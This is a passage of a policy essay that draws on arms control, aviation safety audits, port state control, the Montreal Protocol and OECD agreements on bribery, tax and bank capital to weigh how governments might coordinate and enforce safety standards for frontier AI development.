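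AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes a more ambitious proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to begin negotiating rules immediately. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries supported the move, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. In October, in a committee of the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 163 states had backed negotiations on an instrument. The few opponents included countries that develop the weapons.

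Verification would be difficult even if they changed their minds. A drone that needs a pilot's permission to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner could install different software the day after an inspection. If a government kept the rule, its forces could react more slowly than those of an enemy that had secretly broken it.

Supporters could leave the consensus forum, as opponents of landmines did in the 1990s. The landmine opponents agreed on a full ban in little more than a year, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. A partial treaty can still save many lives when the weapons mainly harm civilians long after a war, but it would do much less to restrain a race among the countries that stayed out.

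### Why inspection can defeat an agreement

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) note that rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, although they spend a great deal on arming to reach an outcome they could have negotiated more cheaply. Their explanation is that a deal needs enough inspection to reassure one side, but not so much that it endangers the other. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the rivals keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

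The game between developers A and B shows how this can happen. When the danger is 10%, each makes a profit of 45 units if both race and 50 if both agree to be careful. Suppose that inspections thorough enough to keep A from cheating would also expose its secrets, reducing its profit by a net 6 units. A would then get 44 units with the agreement and 45 without it, so it would refuse to sign even if it didn't intend to cheat.

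Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after 1991 and in the Cold War. Saddam Hussein feared that inspectors would expose his security services as well as his weapons, and American newspapers later reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on him. The history of nuclear test bans during the Cold War also fits the theory well. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on how many inspectors could visit suspicious sites each year. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal.

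The theory doesn't explain every failure. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) points out that adversaries have to want to negotiate before anyone can work out how to enforce a deal. Stalin probably did not want a deal in 1946, so even a perfect inspection method might not have produced one.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have extended the argument to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. They think the prospects for an agreement depend on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspections must be more intrusive when the two uses look alike. When the technology is widespread, inspectors who enter an ordinary factory or a busy military base will see many things unrelated to the treaty. An agreement is hardest to reach when both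 conditions hold.

Careful design can reduce this problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers a huge commercial industry, yet its members accept inspections. Companies can cover equipment and remove sensitive papers as long as they satisfy the inspectors in some other way, and inspectors can test samples for specific banned chemicals. By 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. Even so, Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

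AI does badly on both of Vaynman and Volpe's properties. The same model can write business software or break into a hospital's network, so inspectors who only confirm that a data centre exists learn little about its purpose. To learn more, they might have to examine code and test results worth billions to the company, on machines that also hold customers' data or run military work. This is the exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe. The strongest objection to the nuclear analogy is that software, like bacteria, copies easily and needs no scarce fissile material. Accounts can show that 8 kg of plutonium is missing, but nothing goes missing when someone copies a model's parameters. The main reply is that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make and which inspectors could count. This reply is convincing for new models, but it doesn't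 help with copies of existing ones, and it will become weaker if better methods let developers train equally dangerous models on far fewer chips.

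## How did aviation, shipping and ozone rules win compliance?

Even if inspectors could count every advanced chip, governments would still need a way to impose serious consequences for a detected breach, which they failed to do with North Korea. In air safety, ship safety and the protection of the ozone layer, they largely solved this problem through trade. A government can turn away a foreign airline, hold a foreign ship in port or refuse another country's refrigerators without having to inspect a secret laboratory.

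### Permission to land

Fifty-two states signed the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members, which sets standards for matters such as pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance. A standard reaches an airline in four steps:

1. ICAO's Council, a group of states that the members elect, adopts the standard.
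2. Each member writes it into national law, and its own regulator licenses airlines, aircraft and crews under that law.
3. A member that can't or won't comply has to notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO informs the others.
4. The others have to recognise that member's certificates and licences only if its requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.

A state can therefore choose laxer rules for itself, but it can't make other states let the resulting aircraft in.

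A government may also claim to comply when it doesn't, so ICAO has audited its members since 1999. Auditors work through a long list of "protocol questions" about a state's laws, staff and inspections, and the state then drafts a plan to correct each failing. Mexico's regulator asked ICAO's regional experts to review its plans, according to ICAO. ICAO can publish poor results, but it can't fine a government or ground an airline.

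The United States can penalize countries that don't supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. Since 1992 its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or codeshare with American airlines (an American airline sells seats on their flights under its own name). According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, assessors judge how well a government supervises its airlines, not the airlines themselves. They look at eight elements, such as its laws, the training of its inspectors and how it resolves safety concerns. They apply ICAO's standards instead of American ones, so a government that fails can't easily complain that it never agreed to them. Countries that pass are placed in Category 1, while those that fail are placed in Category 2 and their airlines can't add flights to the United States.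 In April 2025 the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed China in Category 1 and Bangladesh in Category 2.

### The downgrade of Mexico

Between October 2020 and February 2021, the FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation regulator and found that it fell short of ICAO's minimum standards in several areas. It downgraded Mexico to Category 2 on 25 May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights but not add any, and American airlines had to stop codesharing on them, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). The FAA had downgraded Mexico once before, in 2010, according to Simple Flying's *The FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Air Safety Rating* (2021). Mexico regained its rating within months. In 2021, a deputy minister hoped it would take "less than three months", according to Lincoln Daily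 News' *U.S. downgrades Mexico air safety rating, offers assistance*.

Mexico took nearly 28 months to regain its top US air safety rating. Meanwhile, Aeroméxico could not fly its newly delivered planes to the United States, and Volaris had to freeze several new routes (Madry, 2023). *Mexican airlines lost US$460 million* (Aviación al Día, 2022) describes a study that estimated that the airlines had lost about $460 million and 2.3 million passengers by August 2022. The head of Mexico's air transport chamber told Madry in June 2023 that the losses had passed $1 billion. Both estimates may be too high, because the study came from a tourism business council and a university centre, and the chamber represents the airlines. They are roughly consistent, at about $30 million and $40 million a month.

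US airlines took many of the passengers that Mexican airlines lost. By August 2022, according to AirInsight, American Airlines alone had 21% of the market, while all the Mexican airlines together had about 26%. The downgrade was only part of the reason, because Interjet, a large Mexican airline, had stopped flying in December 2020.

When FAA specialists returned in 2022, they considered the original problems solved but were still worried about Mexico's aviation law, budget and hiring, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety*. Mexico then overhauled the law. According to Mexico News Daily, it also replaced officials and had answered 316 questions from American experts by June 2023. The FAA, which had sent its own people several times to help, restored Mexico's Category 1 rating on 14 September 2023 (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico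 to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023).

The penalty worked partly because it hurt companies that could put pressure on the government at fault. It also did little harm to the United States, whose own airlines gained passengers. This made the threat credible, but it also gave American airlines a commercial reason to welcome the penalty. A good rating doesn't guarantee good supervision. The last audit had raised a minor concern about medical examinations for aviation workers, and a week later Mexico's regulator announced that it would temporarily accept expired ones.

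The system is weaker when the failing regulator is American. Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus model when it designed the 737 MAX, and the FAA left much of the certification work to Boeing's staff. Regulators elsewhere largely relied on the FAA's approval. After two crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019. The FAA grounded it two days later, after most other countries had acted.

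### Inspection in port

A ship is subject to the safety laws of the country whose flag it flies. Some countries let foreign owners register ships for a fee. Owners who find one register too strict can move to another, so these countries have a reason to be lenient. Three of them (Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands) register more than 40% of the world's tonnage. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, writes detailed rules on safety and pollution but has no inspectors to enforce them.

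In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, authorities from fourteen European countries agreed in Paris to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships, and other regions copied them. This is called port state control, and under the Paris agreement it works roughly as follows:

1. A shared database ranks arriving ships by risk, using their age, type, flag and past faults.
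2. An inspector goes aboard and checks the ship's certificates and general condition.
3. If something looks wrong, the inspector examines the ship more closely, for example by having the crew start the fire pumps or lower a lifeboat.
4. If the ship is too dangerous to sail, the port holds it until the owner has repaired it. The owner loses income in the meantime.
5. The inspector records the result. Ships under flags with many detentions face more inspections, and ports across the region can ban a ship that they have had to detain repeatedly.

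Countries in these schemes also apply the main IMO treaties to ships from states that have not joined them, so an owner gains nothing by registering a ship in one of those states.

Port inspections work much better when many ports take part. Suppose an owner can save $100,000 by putting off repairs, but would lose $180,000 if a port held the ship. If the ship visits one port, where the chance of an inspection is 20%, the expected loss is $36,000, so the owner puts off the repairs. If it visits five such ports, the chance of at least one inspection rises to 67% and the expected loss to about $121,000, so repairing the ship is cheaper.

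Port state control also gave competing registers, such as those of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, a commercial reason to improve their detention records, because owners like a flag that attracts few inspections. But owners can still avoid strict ports. Hundreds of old tankers now carry Russian and Iranian oil, often under false or frequently changed flags, to buyers who don't turn them away.

### The carbon price that the IMO could not adopt

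The IMO could have used the same port inspections to enforce a climate rule. Its Net-Zero Framework combines a global fuel standard with a price on greenhouse gas emissions (IMO, 2025). Between 2028 and 2035, large ships would have had to meet increasingly tight limits on emissions from their fuel. Owners who missed the limits would have paid into a fund for cleaner ships and for poorer countries. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025), 63 states supported the plan in April 2025.

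The United States set out to stop the IMO's plan. In August 2025, four cabinet secretaries attacked it as a global carbon tax on Americans. In their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025), they warned other IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate". The threats became more specific on 10 October. Shakil and Baertlein (2025) report that American officials were considering closing US ports to ships from countries that supported the plan, restricting visas, and imposing sanctions on individual officials. A week later, Saudi Arabia proposed delaying the decision for a year. S&P Global reports that 57 countries voted for the delay, 49 voted against it, and 21 abstained.

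The threats were probably not the only reason, since the oil exporters had their own objections. But support recovered when the IMO's environment committee met again in spring 2026 with no decision due. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reports a count by University College London researchers, who found 59 countries in favour of keeping the framework as the basis for talks and 51 in favour of reopening it. Five countries had switched back to supporting it, and ten that had previously abstained now supported it. Datamar News' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain* gives a narrower result, 55 to 51.

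The IMO's next attempt to agree on a carbon price failed in December 2026. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that a working group had already ended without an agreed text, and that some delegations had argued that the relevant treaty did not cover compulsory payments. The IMO used the day reserved for a vote to continue the talks. The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* reports that they ended on 4 December without a deal, and that the United States wanted a voluntary reward scheme instead of any carbon price.

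Delegates did approve a weaker outline for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the two sets of emission limits with one, at least at first, and does not set the figures. A company that misses its target could invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might even profit from them. The IMO has postponed adoption until October 2027, and any alternative text needs approval in April first, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. Ships would not have to comply before about 2030.

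The United States has no veto at the IMO, but it didn't need one in this case. Port inspectors deny access to ships that break a rule, whereas American officials threatened to deny it to countries that didn't oppose one. They objected to the cost, and to a fuel standard that Rubio and his colleagues said would "conveniently benefit China". They still accepted other IMO rules, and the US Coast Guard still detains unsafe foreign ships. If American officials saw an AI standard in the same way, they could make similar threats even if most countries wanted it.

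### Ozone and the cost of staying out

The United States was one of the main supporters of the Montreal Protocol, which countries agreed to in 1987. At the time, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists had found in the 1970s that these gases could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

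The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each group of named chemicals a country may produce and consume. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 has consumed 90, even if some is still in a warehouse. The protocol also weights each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer, so a tonne of halon-1301, a firefighting gas, counts ten times as much as a tonne of the common CFC-11.

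| Countries and chemicals | Freeze | Cuts on the way | End, apart from small exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer countries, CFCs, as agreed in 1987 | 1989 | 20% in 1993, 50% in 1998 | None |
| Richer countries, CFCs, after revision | 1989 | 75% in 1994 | 1996 |
| Poorer countries, CFCs | 1999 | 50% in 2005, 85% in 2007 | 2010 |
| Poorer countries, HCFCs (milder substitutes for CFCs) | 2013 | 35% in 2020, 67.5% in 2025 | 2030 |

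Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls. The scientists who assess the ozone layer for the UN expect it to return to 1980 levels around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

Trade restrictions gave reluctant governments a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. From 1990 members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and they later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members too. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions only by proving that it kept to the protocol's limits. South Korea, an exporter of cars and household appliances, joined in 1992, partly because of the restrictions.

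Threats alone would have been unfair to poorer countries, and perhaps ineffective. China and India, whose people were only beginning to buy refrigerators, refused to sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987 because richer countries had caused nearly all the damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 the richer countries agreed to pay the extra cost of converting factories in poorer ones. The Multilateral Fund they set up has since provided more than $4 billion. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its committee. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

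It also helped that a few chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could develop substitutes, and a worldwide deadline guaranteed them customers. In 1986 American producers accepted the idea of an international limit, partly because they feared an American law that would not bind their European rivals. Anthropic similarly wants rules that bind its competitors.

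Cheating has been rare, but it has happened. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries claimed to have stopped making it. Researchers later used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were illegally using CFC-11 to make foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Atmospheric measurements revealed the breach without factory inspections, but only after about five years.

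### Why did joining pay?

In each case, access to something valuable depends on compliance. Suppose complying with a rule costs a country 10 units a year and its exports earn a yearly profit of 40 units. If members of the agreement buy a tenth of those exports, the country loses only 4 units by staying out, so it does not join. Joining becomes the better choice once members buy more than a quarter of its exports. If they buy half, for example, it would lose 20 units by staying out. Each country that joins increases what the rest lose by staying out, so it helps to begin with the largest markets.

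| Test | Aviation | Ship safety | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the racers | Airlines that fly abroad | Ships that visit strict ports, whatever their flag | Every country, and so every producer |
| Limits something measurable | Partly, since auditors must judge laws and staff | Mostly, since inspectors can test equipment | Yes, tonnes of named chemicals |
| Makes breaches detectable | Audits by ICAO and the FAA | Inspections in many ports | Trade records and air samples |
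| Makes breaches costly | No new routes | Detention, then a ban | Lost trade |
| Can be revised in time | Yes, for technical rules | Yes for most safety rules, but the carbon price stalled | Yes, members brought deadlines forward |

These agreements differ most in the fourth row from the OECD's questionnaire and the UN's panel, neither of which can penalize a developer. Governments could try something similar with AI by banning the sale of models from countries that supervise developers badly. Some scholars have proposed certifying countries for this purpose.

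### How far does the comparison with AGI hold?

Aviation regulators mostly deal with a mature product. They have investigated crashes for a century, and a new airliner has much in common with the last one. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had a short list of chemicals and could measure each in tonnes. Nobody has a comparable list of what makes a frontier model dangerous, and the next model may do things that no earlier one could. An FAA-style assessment is still possible, since the FAA examines a government's laws, inspectors and powers, which can also be examined for AI. But an AI regulator could do well on all of these and still approve a dangerous model, because its tests might miss the danger.

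A bigger difference is that no state expected to gain decisive power by breaking these rules. Weak supervision gave Mexico no advantage over the United States, and a country that kept using CFCs had slightly cheaper refrigerators. In the example with developers A and B, a lone cheat gains 22 units when the danger is 10%, so a certain loss of 60 units in foreign sales would deter it. If its government thought that reaching AGI first would bring military dominance worth 500 units, the same loss would not be enough to deter cheating.

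A model that can't be sold abroad is still useful at home, where its developer could use it for AI research or the government could use it for defence, whereas an aircraft that can't land abroad earns nothing on that route. Denying market access is therefore a good way to put pressure on a company that wants customers, but a poor way to put pressure on a state-funded project. Most frontier developers today are private companies with very high chip costs, so this pressure could work on them now. It would work better if the standard required only tests and safeguards, because developers would still have a product to sell afterwards, as DuPont did. A long ban on further development would leave them with much less to sell and make them more tempted to stay outside the agreement.

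The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. This meant that no country had to make sacrifices while the biggest polluters stayed out. An AI treaty could use a similar rule based on computing power, but the United States has so much of the known AI computing power that the other countries together could not reach two-thirds without it. The rule would therefore reassure countries that joined, but also give the United States a veto, which it lacks at the IMO.

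## How have the OECD and similar clubs stopped races to the bottom?

Small groups of governments, most of them working through the OECD, have limited competition among themselves on chemical tests, bribery, export loans, company taxes and bank safety without the whole world's agreement. In each field, a government could help its own companies by being lax. Each time, some important countries stayed out, and the United States, the largest member, later drew back from three of the five agreements.

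### Chemical tests that every member accepts

In the 1970s, a company that wanted to sell a new pesticide in ten countries might have to repeat the same safety tests for ten governments. But relying on foreign results was risky for a government. That decade, American investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested products for many manufacturers, had invented some of its data.

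The OECD's Council addressed both problems with a binding Decision in May 1981. Under the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), members must accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed two sets of rules:

- Test guidelines describe how to carry out a particular test. In one of them, a laboratory keeps fish for 96 hours in water that contains the chemical and counts how many die. There are now more than 160 such methods.
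- The principles of good laboratory practice cover the management and records of any study. The laboratory has to put one person in charge of the whole study, write a plan before it starts and keep the raw data. Staff who take no part in the study check the work.

A laboratory could still claim to follow these rules when it didn't. According to the Government of Canada, the members agreed in 1989 to inspect laboratories and audit studies, and they are required to accept a country's data only if it does both. The OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice* explains that OECD teams visit and evaluate the national inspection programmes. A non-member can take part provisionally, and becomes a full participant once its inspection programme passes the OECD's evaluation. The OECD counts seven non-members in the system, including Brazil and India but not China.

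Every participant has a good reason to supervise its laboratories, because exporters have little use for results that other countries can refuse. The system also saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year, according to a 2019 estimate.

The Decision stops countries from competing through sloppy tests, though they can still compete by approving chemicals too easily. Members have to accept the data, but they decide which tests to require and what to conclude from the results. For example, the European Union took the weedkiller atrazine off the market about twenty years ago, while American farmers still use it.

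A similar system for AI would need test guidelines first. Suppose evaluators in Japan test whether a model can break into a company's network, and regulators in Britain and Canada have to accept the result. Small differences in method could greatly change that result. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in 65% of ten-attempt tests. The guidelines would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, and how hard the testers try to get round its safeguards.

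Good laboratory practice would be easier to copy. Evaluators could record exactly which version of a model they tested, keep complete logs and have uninvolved colleagues check the work, even while scientists disagree about which tests are best. The OECD's way of updating its guidelines would also suit AI. Its members have amended them almost every year, and in 2018 the Council authorised a specialist committee to make the changes itself.

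However, a chemical's properties stay the same after a test, whereas a developer can alter a model in an afternoon. Developers can also train a model on a published test, so members might have to publish the method but keep the questions secret. Mutual acceptance of test results saves money only where several governments already require tests, and few do for frontier models. An AI version could keep national testing laws compatible, but governments would have to pass those laws first.

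### A bribery law that began in one country

In the mid-1970s, more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which makes it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win business. No other major exporter had such a law, and German companies could deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. American companies complained that they were losing contracts to rivals who paid bribes.

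Congress softened the law somewhat in 1988, but it also asked the president to persuade other OECD countries to pass similar ones. In 1997 they signed a convention that requires every party to make bribing foreign officials a crime. According to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026), the convention's members, including Ukraine, which is still joining, account for over two-thirds of world exports and almost 90% of outgoing foreign direct investment. China is the largest exporter outside the convention.

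Peer reviews have had mixed results. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into the arms maker BAE Systems and its Saudi contracts after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The reviewers bluntly criticised both the decision and Britain's outdated law, and in 2010 Parliament passed one of the world's strictest bribery laws. Spain has been slower. In 2022 its reviewers made 70 recommendations. By their follow-up report, Spain had carried out 15 fully and 21 partly, and had not acted on the other 34, according to the National Law Review's *Spain’s Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025). In July 2026 the reviewers praised Latvia's progress but found significant shortcomings in Slovakia (Boguslawski, 2026).

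American prosecutors made up for some of this unevenness. Their law also covers foreign companies that list shares in the United States. In 2008, the German company Siemens paid about $1.6 billion to settle cases in the United States and Germany. Countries have worked together more often since then. The OECD examined 31 bribery cases that several countries had resolved jointly by March 2026, according to anticor.world (2026).

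On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days, because he thought the law put American companies at a disadvantage. American companies had made the same complaint in the 1970s, but by 2025 most of their main competitors were subject to similar laws. Prosecutors resumed work in June under narrower guidelines, which give priority to cases that involve drug cartels or in which identifiable American companies lost business because of bribes. Prosecutors are now probably more likely to target a foreign company that uses a bribe to beat an American one than an American company that pays bribes.

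The pause weakened the convention but did not end it. Other members kept their laws, and in March 2025 Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint task force on bribery. American prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge, so a later government could still punish American companies for bribes they paid during the pause. The threat of later punishment would be a weaker deterrent to an AI developer that expects to win the race within five years.

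### Cheap loans for foreign buyers

Many governments lend money to foreign customers of their own exporters. Suppose a foreign power company needs $100 million for turbines and banks charge 9% interest. A government that offers the loan at 6% gives up about $3 million in the first year to help its manufacturer. If a rival government makes the same offer, neither manufacturer has an advantage, and taxpayers in one of the two countries still subsidize the buyer's loan.

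In 1978 a group of mostly rich countries agreed to limit such offers, for instance by setting minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods. Global Trade Review's *Attention turns to OECD Arrangement reform as government export credit talks stall* describes this Arrangement as a "gentleman's agreement". Participants tell one another about certain offers and may match a rival's better terms, so a government that breaks the rules can't count on winning the order. According to the OECD's *Arrangement and sector understandings*, loans that comply also have a safe haven under the World Trade Organization's rules on subsidies, which gives governments some legal protection.

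Governments looked for ways round the limits, and the group responded with new rules. Some governments added a small gift to a cheap export loan, called the package aid, and required the recipient to buy the donor's goods. The participants raised the minimum gift from 20% to 25% of the package in 1985, and agreed in 1987 to raise it to 35%, according to the OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026). At 35%, a government has to give away at least $35 million of a $100 million package, which makes it expensive to win orders this way.

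The group also brought in Brazil, which does not belong to the OECD. Brazil's Embraer and Canada's Bombardier were competing to sell regional jets, and each government was helping its own company with cheap finance. Brazil agreed to the group's rules for aircraft in 2007.

China never joined the Arrangement, and its state banks became some of the world's largest export lenders. Global Trade Review reports that the Arrangement has lost influence as a result. The Arrangement's participants increasingly use other trade programmes, which don't count as official export credits and so escape the limits. TXF's *The OECD regulatory framework and the benefits of international cooperation* describes a working group from 2012 that was meant to agree on common rules with China, Brazil, India and Russia, but the talks stalled.

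In 2023 the participants loosened their own limits. Buyers can now take up to 15 years to repay a standard loan, up from 8.5 years in rich OECD countries and 10 years elsewhere. Atkins's *Coming to an Arrangement* links the reform to competition with China and India. The participants still refuse to support coal power plants that don't capture their emissions. But the Arrangement limits only what its participants offer, and China loses nothing by staying outside.

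### A tax that another country can collect

Governments also compete for investment by cutting taxes on profits. The average tax rate on company profits fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% two decades later. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% in talks organised by the OECD. Multinational groups with a yearly revenue of at least €750 million have to pay at least that rate in each country where they operate.

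Suppose such a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5%. It pays €5 million there, €10 million short of the 15% minimum. The low-tax country can collect the difference first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can. If neither does, other countries where the group has staff and property can share the €10 million. Deloitte's *Tax News & Views* (2026) calls this last rule a backstop. The table shows who receives what, in millions of euros, ignoring a small exemption that depends on the group's payroll and equipment.

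| Who collects the missing tax | Low-tax country | Headquarters country | Other countries | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| The low-tax country | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| The headquarters country | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Other countries | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

Once enough countries apply these rules, a 5% rate no longer attracts the group, because it pays €15 million anyway. The low-tax country gains nothing from its low rate and lets another government take €10 million it could have collected itself. Ireland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have all introduced domestic top-up taxes. The backstop also covers groups from countries that haven't adopted the minimum tax, so a government can't protect its companies by staying out.

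This is why the American withdrawal in 2025 led to a confrontation. President Biden's government had supported the agreement, but Congress never wrote it into law. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States. Other countries could still use the backstop to tax American groups, so Republicans in Congress prepared a bill to raise taxes on investors from countries that did. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups, and the Republicans dropped the proposal.

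The exemption still needed the support of the wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions that negotiates these rules. A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* reports that some EU members were still objecting in December, and that the group missed its end-of-year deadline. It reached a deal on 5 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that neither the headquarters rule nor the backstop now applies to multinationals with an American parent, on the grounds that American law already taxes their profits firmly enough. The exemption covers financial years from 1 January 2026. Other countries can ask for the same treatment, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*, but RSM reports that only the United States qualified when the deal was announced.

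American law taxes the foreign profits of American groups as a whole instead of country by country. Suppose an American group earns €100 million in a country that charges 5% and €100 million in one that charges 25%. Its average rate is 15%, so it would normally owe no American top-up and would pay €30 million in all. A European group with the same profits could owe €40 million, because the high tax in one country doesn't offset the low tax in the other. European companies now have much the same complaint that American ones had about bribery in the 1970s.

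Low-tax countries may still apply their domestic top-up taxes to American multinationals, and the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) describes those taxes as a primary mechanism of the system. But a country whose foreign investors are mostly American now has less reason to keep such a tax, because if it dropped the tax, no other government would collect the money under the OECD rules. The members plan to review whether competition remains fair.

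Negotiating at the UN would not have avoided American opposition. When governments met there in February 2025 to begin work on a separate tax convention, the American delegation walked out.

### How much of their own money must banks risk?

A bank's capital is roughly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with little capital can make more loans for each dollar its owners put in, so lax capital rules give a country's banks an advantage. In the 1980s, American and British bankers complained that their Japanese rivals held little capital.

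The American and British authorities agreed on a common standard in January 1987 and considered applying it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan soon reached an understanding with them. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, adopted an accord that required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary €100 loan to a company required €8 of capital, while a €100 mortgage, which counted as half as risky, required €4.

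The accord was not a treaty, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted it, partly because a bank from a country with weak rules could have trouble getting permission to open in a major financial centre. Since 2012 the committee has also graded its members' rules and published the results. It graded the EU "materially non-compliant" in 2014, but the EU kept several of its exceptions.

After the 2008 financial crisis the committee wrote a stricter version, Basel III, and large banks have roughly doubled their capital ratios since 2011. The committee agreed the last parts in 2017, and its members were originally supposed to apply them from 2022, but these parts have been much harder to put into effect.

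American regulators proposed in 2023 to raise large banks' capital requirements by up to 20%. The banks lobbied hard against this, and a new proposal from March 2026 would instead cut the requirements by about 5%, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the US Federal Reserve, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

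Since January 2025, the EU has applied the whole package except the rules on trading risks, which it has postponed twice. When the European Commission announced the second delay in 2025, the responsible commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, called "hesitations elsewhere" worrying, according to EUbusiness. In June 2026 the Commission decided to offset the extra capital the rules require from affected banks for three years from January 2027, because it expected other major jurisdictions to start late and wanted European banks to compete on equal terms, according to its *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. Britain plans to apply most of the package from January 2027, but has delayed until 2028 the trading rules for banks that use their own risk models, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*.

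According to the Council of the EU, EU law lets the Commission postpone the trading rules for up to two years, or adjust them for up to three, if other countries deviate significantly. This makes it easier for a government to go first, because its companies won't be stuck with a strict rule that no rival follows. But it also means that one large country can delay everyone else by hesitating to adopt the rules.

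### What happened when the United States drew back?

None of these agreements collapsed when the United States drew back. Other governments went on prosecuting bribery, but they exempted American companies from most of the minimum tax and delayed or softened their own banking rules. Their reactions differed partly because a country that prosecutes bribery may lose an occasional contract, whereas its banks compete with American banks every day. AI developers are more like the banks in this respect, so a delay by American regulators would probably spread to other countries. In the tax case, other governments also faced American retaliation, as supporters of the shipping carbon price did.

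Membership mattered less when a club could pressure companies in non-member countries. Governments can refuse test data from unsupervised laboratories, fine foreign companies that list shares on their stock exchanges, or collect tax that another country chose not to collect. Regulators in New York and London could threaten to apply their own standard to foreign banks. The export credit group had no similar way to pressure Chinese lenders, and its members eventually relaxed their limits.

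A club could adapt the minimum tax to AI. If a developer's own government didn't require an independent evaluation, the countries where the developer wanted to sell its model could run the missing tests and bill the developer. A lax government could then no longer save its developers money by letting them skip the tests, as long as they wanted to sell in those countries.

But a developer in a race also skips tests to save time. If foreign governments began a three-month test only when the developer applied to sell its model, the developer could keep using the model at home during the test, while a competitor under a stricter government might have to wait for the test results before using its own model.

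## What are governments and scholars now proposing?

Proposals for AI safety standards differ mainly in whether they would slow a developer's research as well as its sales. A *safety floor* is a minimum standard that every developer must meet, however fast it works. A *limit on pace* restricts how quickly, or how far, developers may make their models more capable. Governments have proposed almost only safety floors, while the strictest limits on pace come from researchers and campaigners.

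### How a floor differs from a limit

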